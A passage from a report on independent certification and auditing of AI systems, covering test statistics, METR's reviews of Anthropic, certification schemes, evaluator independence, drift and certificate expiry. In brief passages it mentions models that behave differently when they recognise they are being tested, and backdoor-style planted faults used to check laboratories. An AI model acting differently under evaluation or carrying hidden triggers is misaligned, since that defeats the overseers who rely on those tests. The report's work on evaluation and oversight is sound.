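A calculation shows why this second criticism matters. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, then runs tests that never raise false alarms, and they find nothing. If the tests would catch such a model 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If they would catch it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Either way, the assessor's report would contain the same sentence, "We found no evidence of dangerous misalignment."

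The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding them may have been justified, but it gave the public too favourable a picture. An assessor who sees secret evidence should therefore at least state whether it made the conclusion more or less favourable.

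METR had far more access for two documents it published in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, but that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. The public risk report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

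Only METR became better informed through its greater access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such disclosure is a sensible minimum for any certificate based on confidential evidence, although outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement.

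### Test the product or audit the process?

Nessler and colleagues want statistical testing to be the mandatory core of every conformity assessment. They argue that a trustworthy AI system differs from a careless one only in how precisely its developers defined its domain and whether someone tested it on random cases from that domain. Regulators judge drugs by randomised trials rather than by the laboratory's paperwork. Testing is even more important for machine learning, because small changes at the start of training can produce a very different model, so even a perfect procedure does not guarantee a good result. They warn that certifying systems on documentation alone would create a "false illusion of trust".

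According to a footnote, models from repeated training runs often perform about equally well. This slightly supports the other side, since it suggests that a sound process tends to produce models of similar quality.

Process audits can cover what tests leave out. A test measures one version of a system on the cases and metrics that somebody chose. It cannot show whether the developers obtained their data lawfully, will notice a fault next year, or have a plan for withdrawing a bad version. For extremely rare failures, evidence about development may be almost the only evidence available, as in aviation. Process audits also cover more products. If a company updates 50 models every month, testing every update would take 600 tests a year and, at 300 cases per test, 180,000 freshly labelled cases. One audit can examine the procedure behind all of those updates.

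Checking an accuracy figure requires an outcome test, while a process audit can show that the provider kept test data separate, reported failed tests and applied the same method to its other models. An independent body could reasonably test the highest-risk systems individually and use audits to decide how often to test the others.

Both sides also have a commercial interest. TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells product tests, employs one of the three people who wrote the case for testing. The French testing institute LNE sells process certification.

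### What BSI, LNE and TRUSTIFAI offer

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Where the requirements come from |
|---|---|---|
| BSI, AI Performance | Performance, bias and robustness of a system or component | The manufacturer's claims |
| LNE, process certification | Design, development, evaluation and maintenance | LNE's own standard |
| TRUSTIFAI, TRUSTED AI | A system in its defined use, plus software development and data protection | The system's risk analysis and the scheme's rules |

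*AI Performance*, from the British standards body BSI, offers independent verification that a system meets the manufacturer's claims, using metrics from international standards. BSI also checks whether the development methods follow current standards. The usefulness of a verified claim depends on how demanding the claim is. If a test confirms a manufacturer's claim of 75% accuracy, the product may still not be accurate enough for the job.

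LNE developed its scheme with a working group of developers, evaluators and users. Its auditors examine, for example, how a developer turns customers' needs into specifications, checks the quality of its databases and chooses evaluation metrics. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* states that the standard sets no requirements for the AI functions themselves. Yet on the same page LNE promises buyers confidence in the performance of the systems they acquire and tells developers that certification will "guarantee the performance" of their algorithms, which a process certificate can't do. LNE also has the skills to test products, and reports more than 900 evaluations of AI systems, so a buyer should ask whether a supplier paid for process certification or product testing.

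TRUSTIFAI is a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA and its two research partners in Linz and Hagenberg. According to its press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), it offers to take companies from an initial gap analysis through technical inspections to a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA. Its managing director, Michael Weberberger, argues that companies need not wait for the European standards. This scheme comes closest to the procedure for the hiring software, because it tests a system against requirements for a defined use. However, TÜV AUSTRIA could face a conflict of interest if TRUSTIFAI's staff not only listed a system's faults but also advised the provider on how to fix them, because it would then be judging work that its own joint venture had helped to shape.

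### Who pays, and who picks the tester?

Providers usually pay for their own certification, so a laboratory known for strictness may lose business. Letting providers choose the laboratory also makes substandard systems more likely to pass. Suppose ten laboratories offer the same test. Nine have a 5% chance of passing a system that just misses the requirement, and one, which labels its cases carelessly, has a 20% chance. Providers with weak systems will choose the careless one if they know about it. If an authority assigned laboratories at random, such a system would have a 6.5% chance of passing on average.

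A fee fixed in advance and due whatever the result would also help. Companies would still have to pay for testing, which is hardest for small ones. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reports concern that mandatory certification before release could protect established companies from new competitors. Public funding for tests of small providers' products could reduce that effect.

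The European Commission's AI Office is developing a system for scoring the outside evaluators of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It presented a proposal to 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying how to score financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

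Anthropic sets similar conditions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. But Anthropic chose METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough to be a check at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with comparable ties might have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

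METR's published criticism is good evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and has disputed the company's view of its own warning threshold. But readers cannot know whether a reviewer with weaker ties would have been harsher, and a company that can end an evaluator's access has power over it even if it never uses that power. A legal right of access, like a bank supervisor's, would answer this objection better than any promise.

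As another safeguard, Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that outside scientists can judge them too. This would make it harder for companies to hire overly friendly evaluators. Anthropic's redactions show how easily such publication conflicts with trade secrets.

### What the tester has to know

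Testing the hiring software takes someone who understands recruitment, someone who can plan a sample, and an engineer who can detect leaked data. For general-purpose models, the AI Office wants expertise in the relevant risk as well as evaluation skills. Anthropic also expects evaluators to know how tests can go wrong, for example when a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

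Such people may be hard to find in large numbers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, but independent third-party firms are only a small part of it. The British government considers these firms particularly important and says they face many barriers.

An accreditation body could test each laboratory by giving it a set of systems with planted faults, such as a leaked test set or a secret phrase that changes the answer. Ten faults would give only a rough estimate, because a laboratory that found eight would have a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for its detection rate on similar faults.

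The standards for assessors are less specific. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. A body that meets these requirements has shown that it can audit how a company manages AI, but not that it can find a leaked test set or calculate a confidence interval. ISO/IEC 42007 deals with the design of conformity assessment schemes for AI, and prEN 18285 is the planned European framework for conformity assessment.

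## How long does a certificate stay true?

A laboratory that tests the hiring software in March learns how one version handled applications from around that time. The certificate can later become false if the provider changes the software or if the conditions in which it is used change.

### When the world changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* distinguishes two forms. In data drift, P(*x*), the probability of receiving an input *x*, changes. In concept drift, P(*y*|*x*), the probability that *y* is the right answer for input *x*, changes.

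In the earlier example of data drift, 30% of applications arrived as scans, which the test had not included, and accuracy fell from 92% to about 87%. Suppose instead that the applications stay the same, but the employer starts accepting a foreign diploma that it used to reject. If 10% of applicants have this diploma, and the software was right to reject them all before, it is now wrong about all of them, and accuracy falls from 92% to 82%.

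Testers can detect data drift without fresh labels by comparing recent inputs with the test set. Schweighofer and colleagues use a neural network to reduce each input to a short list of numbers, then run a statistical test on each number with a Bonferroni correction. They also show that, if the right answers stay the same, the error rate cannot rise by more than the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, a measure that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When 30% of the inputs are scans, the distance is 0.3, so accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points, although it actually falls by 5. In the diploma example, the right answers change, so accuracy falls by 10 points even though the distance is zero.

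Comparing inputs can also flag a harmless change. For example, a factory may start painting more parts red, but the certificate remains valid if the scratch detector meets its requirement for each colour. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore want testers to check a detected shift on new labelled cases. Concept drift may not show in the inputs, so a certifier needs some new labels even when the inputs look unchanged.

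### A national algorithm that got worse

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate how likely each of more than 5 million veterans is to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Its developers trained it on data from 2016, and the agency put it into use in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the algorithm's scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the hospitalizations and deaths that followed. They counted the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as high-risk.

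| Scores from December | Went to hospital or died | Precision | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% | 89.8% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% | 89.9% |

Precision fell by more than a fifth in the two years after deployment. The increase in the false alarm rate between 2016 and 2020 meant 18,288 more false alarms. Accuracy and AUROC remained stable, so monitoring only those two metrics would not have revealed the decline.

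Precision fell mostly because fewer veterans went to hospital or died within the 90 days during the pandemic, while the high-risk group was still a tenth of all veterans. Even if sensitivity had stayed exactly at its 2016 level, precision would have dropped to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also found large changes in 19 of the algorithm's inputs, such as the use of telehealth, but retraining it without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the decline. A certificate that stated 18% precision would have become false, even though a stated sensitivity of 47% would still have been true.

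Precision can even fall because a system works. If extra care keeps a high-risk veteran out of hospital, the records show a false alarm.

Some declines appear sooner. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, using a threshold set on data from about 2016 and without letting the AI affect anyone's care. At the two services that ran the sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUROC was still 0.98, so it ranked the images as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited them. Newer scanners were one likely reason. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those examined on an older model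 from the same manufacturer.

The researchers noticed the problem after about two weeks, because recalls can be counted without waiting for a diagnosis. They raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second rate was still more than 5 points above the human reader's, although the target was a difference of at most 2 points. A fall in sensitivity would have been much harder to detect, because the whole trial included only 73 cancers found at screening. With that number, a 95% interval around a sensitivity of 90% would extend about 7 points to each side.

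Performance does not always decline. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) found no drift in a hospital's blood culture tool during a year of monitoring from October 2021, even though COVID-19 rules and treatment changed monthly.

### Why repeated checks need their own statistics

Suppose recruiters judge 250 new applications every month, and a certifier tests whether the software's agreement rate has fallen below 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If the true rate stays at exactly 90%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

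If the tester recalculates an ordinary 95% interval each month from all the cases so far, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, with at least a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows how to calculate them. The certifier can check the results at any time and stop testing for any reason without losing this guarantee.

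The method works like a series of bets against a claim. To test a claimed accuracy of 90%, the certifier starts with 1 point and multiplies the total by 1.5 after each wrong answer and by 0.944 (0.85/0.90) after each right one. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1. In a fair game that starts with 1 point, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The certifier can therefore reject the claim as soon as the total reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim over the whole period. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, reaching 20 takes about 90 cases on average.

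To get an interval, the certifier bets against every possible accuracy in this way and keeps the values it has not rejected. With a fixed bet size, the intervals eventually stop narrowing, so Howard and colleagues combine bets of many sizes.

The price is a wider interval. These are approximate 95% intervals for software that agrees with the recruiters on 92% of applications:

| Cases so far | One look | Twelve planned looks | Any number of looks |
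|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ± 3.4 points | ± 4.4 points | ± 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | ± 1.7 points | ± 2.2 points | ± 2.6 points |
| 3,000 | ± 1.0 points | ± 1.3 points | ± 1.5 points |

The middle column uses a method that Stuart Pocock published in 1977 for clinical trials. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) extends it so that the analyst can check the results after every case between a fixed start and a fixed end. The resulting width is between those in the last two columns. This suits a certificate with an expiry date, because nobody needs a guarantee for checks after that date.

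A good record can hide a recent decline. If accuracy is 94% for eleven months and 80% in the twelfth, the average for the year is still 92.8%. In the betting version, the points would have shrunk to almost nothing during the good months. The certifier can instead start a new bet every month. Raising the limit from 20 points to 240 then keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm at 5%, but detecting a fall to 80% takes about 160 cases instead of 90.

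### When the provider changes the system

An update can improve a system overall and still make some claims about it false. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography AI, on the same 117,709 examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It also gave that score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. Among 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, the number with the highest score fell by only one, but 23 had moved up to that score and 24 had dropped below it.

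One product name may cover several versions. The Epic Sepsis Model warns American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For the first version, the developer reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled figure of 0.65 from outside studies. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version at four health systems. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. The four health systems had also tuned the second version to their own patients, and the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital could not tell from a certificate for "the Epic Sepsis Model" which version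 or local tuning it covers.

Regulators and researchers draw the line for a new assessment in different places:

| Approach | When a new assessment is needed |
|---|---|
| AI Act: "substantial modification" | The provider changes the intended purpose, or makes a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance |
| FDA: predetermined change control plan | The manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan that the FDA authorised |
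| Levy and Perl's proposal | The provider makes any material update, or the operating domain changes |

The AI Act's test is hard to apply without numerical requirements, because someone has to decide whether a drop from 92% to 89% "affects compliance". For hiring software, the provider makes that decision itself. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

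An FDA plan describes future changes, their risks, and the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For the mammography AI, a plan might let the provider adjust the threshold within stated limits after a test on 200 known cancers. This approach is the most practical of the three for frequent updates, provided the pass marks are strict and the provider has no access to the test cases.

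Levy and Perl propose retesting every materially updated system with the original perturbation set and failure limit. They consider this manageable because their test is automatic and needs no access to the model's weights. Schweighofer and colleagues agree that test results cannot carry over to a changed model.

One suggested way to keep repeated retests from raising the risk of a false pass is the fallback procedure, which divides the permitted risk among updates in advance. Suppose a plan covers five updates with a total risk of 5%, or 1% each. The first update must pass at the 1% level. If it does, its 1% is added to the second update's share, so the second only needs to pass at the 2% level. If the second also passes, the third only needs to pass at 3%. After a failure, the next update has only its own 1%. A simpler alternative tests every update at 5%, but after one failure no later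 update can pass.

### Models that change every few weeks

A model updated every two weeks has 26 versions a year. If each gets an equal share of the 5%, an update that follows a failure must pass at the 0.19% level. If the true accuracy is 94% and the requirement is 90%, passing at that level takes about 710 cases instead of 300. If labelling takes three weeks, the laboratory will finish each test after customers have moved to a newer version.

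It takes less work to compare the new version with the certified one. Suppose both versions process the same 10,000 recent applications and give different answers on 200. Recruiters have to judge only those 200, and the new version's accuracy across all 10,000 can be at most two percentage points lower. If the new version is right on 110 of the 200 and the certified one on the other 90, accuracy has risen by 0.2 points. The comparison should always use the certified version rather than the previous update, because ten updates that each lower accuracy by half a point would together lower it by five. The certifier still has to check that the certified version performs well on current applications.

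A provider that builds on another company's model may not know when that model changes. The insurer with the claims assistant could use a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter, and the certificate should then expire when the supplier retires that version. Otherwise, the insurer can send the same questions every day and check whether the answers change, although a small set of questions will miss rare changes. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That agreement should include notice of updates. If the insurer has neither a fixed version nor notice of updates, a certifier can state only what the assistant scored on a particular date.

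### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in Annex I products, and the body can extend it after a reassessment. Four years would have been too long for the veterans' algorithm, but an annual retest might have been unnecessary for the blood culture tool. A certificate can deal with this by combining a latest expiry date with events that end it sooner. For the hiring software, the entries might be:

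| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Hash of the software file, including all settings |
| Test date and cases | March 2027; 1,000 applications received that month |
| Latest expiry | 31 March 2028 |
| Weekly checks without labels | Share of scanned applications; share of applicants that the software accepts |
| Monthly check with labels | 250 random applications, judged by recruiters |
| Triggers for a retest | Scans exceed 5%; the acceptance rate moves by more than 5 points; the employer changes its criteria; the provider makes a change outside the update plan |
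| Trigger for suspension | The monthly check raises an alarm (at most a 5% risk of a false alarm per year) |
| Trigger for withdrawal | The software fails a retest on new applications, or the provider concealed a change |

The measures monitored should depend on how people use the system. For the veterans' algorithm, that meant precision, because managers used the high-risk list to judge whether the right patients were receiving palliative care. Kolla and colleagues want regular performance audits as a condition of recertification, and suggest that regulators set how much drift is acceptable.

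An alarm may be false, so it should lead to suspension of the certificate and a retest before any withdrawal. The retest needs enough cases that good software is unlikely to fail it by chance.

The certifier cannot run these checks alone, because the employer has the applications and knows when its criteria change, and the provider knows when it has changed the software. The certificate should require both to report these changes. A public register should show whether the certificate is valid, suspended or withdrawn, so that other employers do not keep relying on an old copy.
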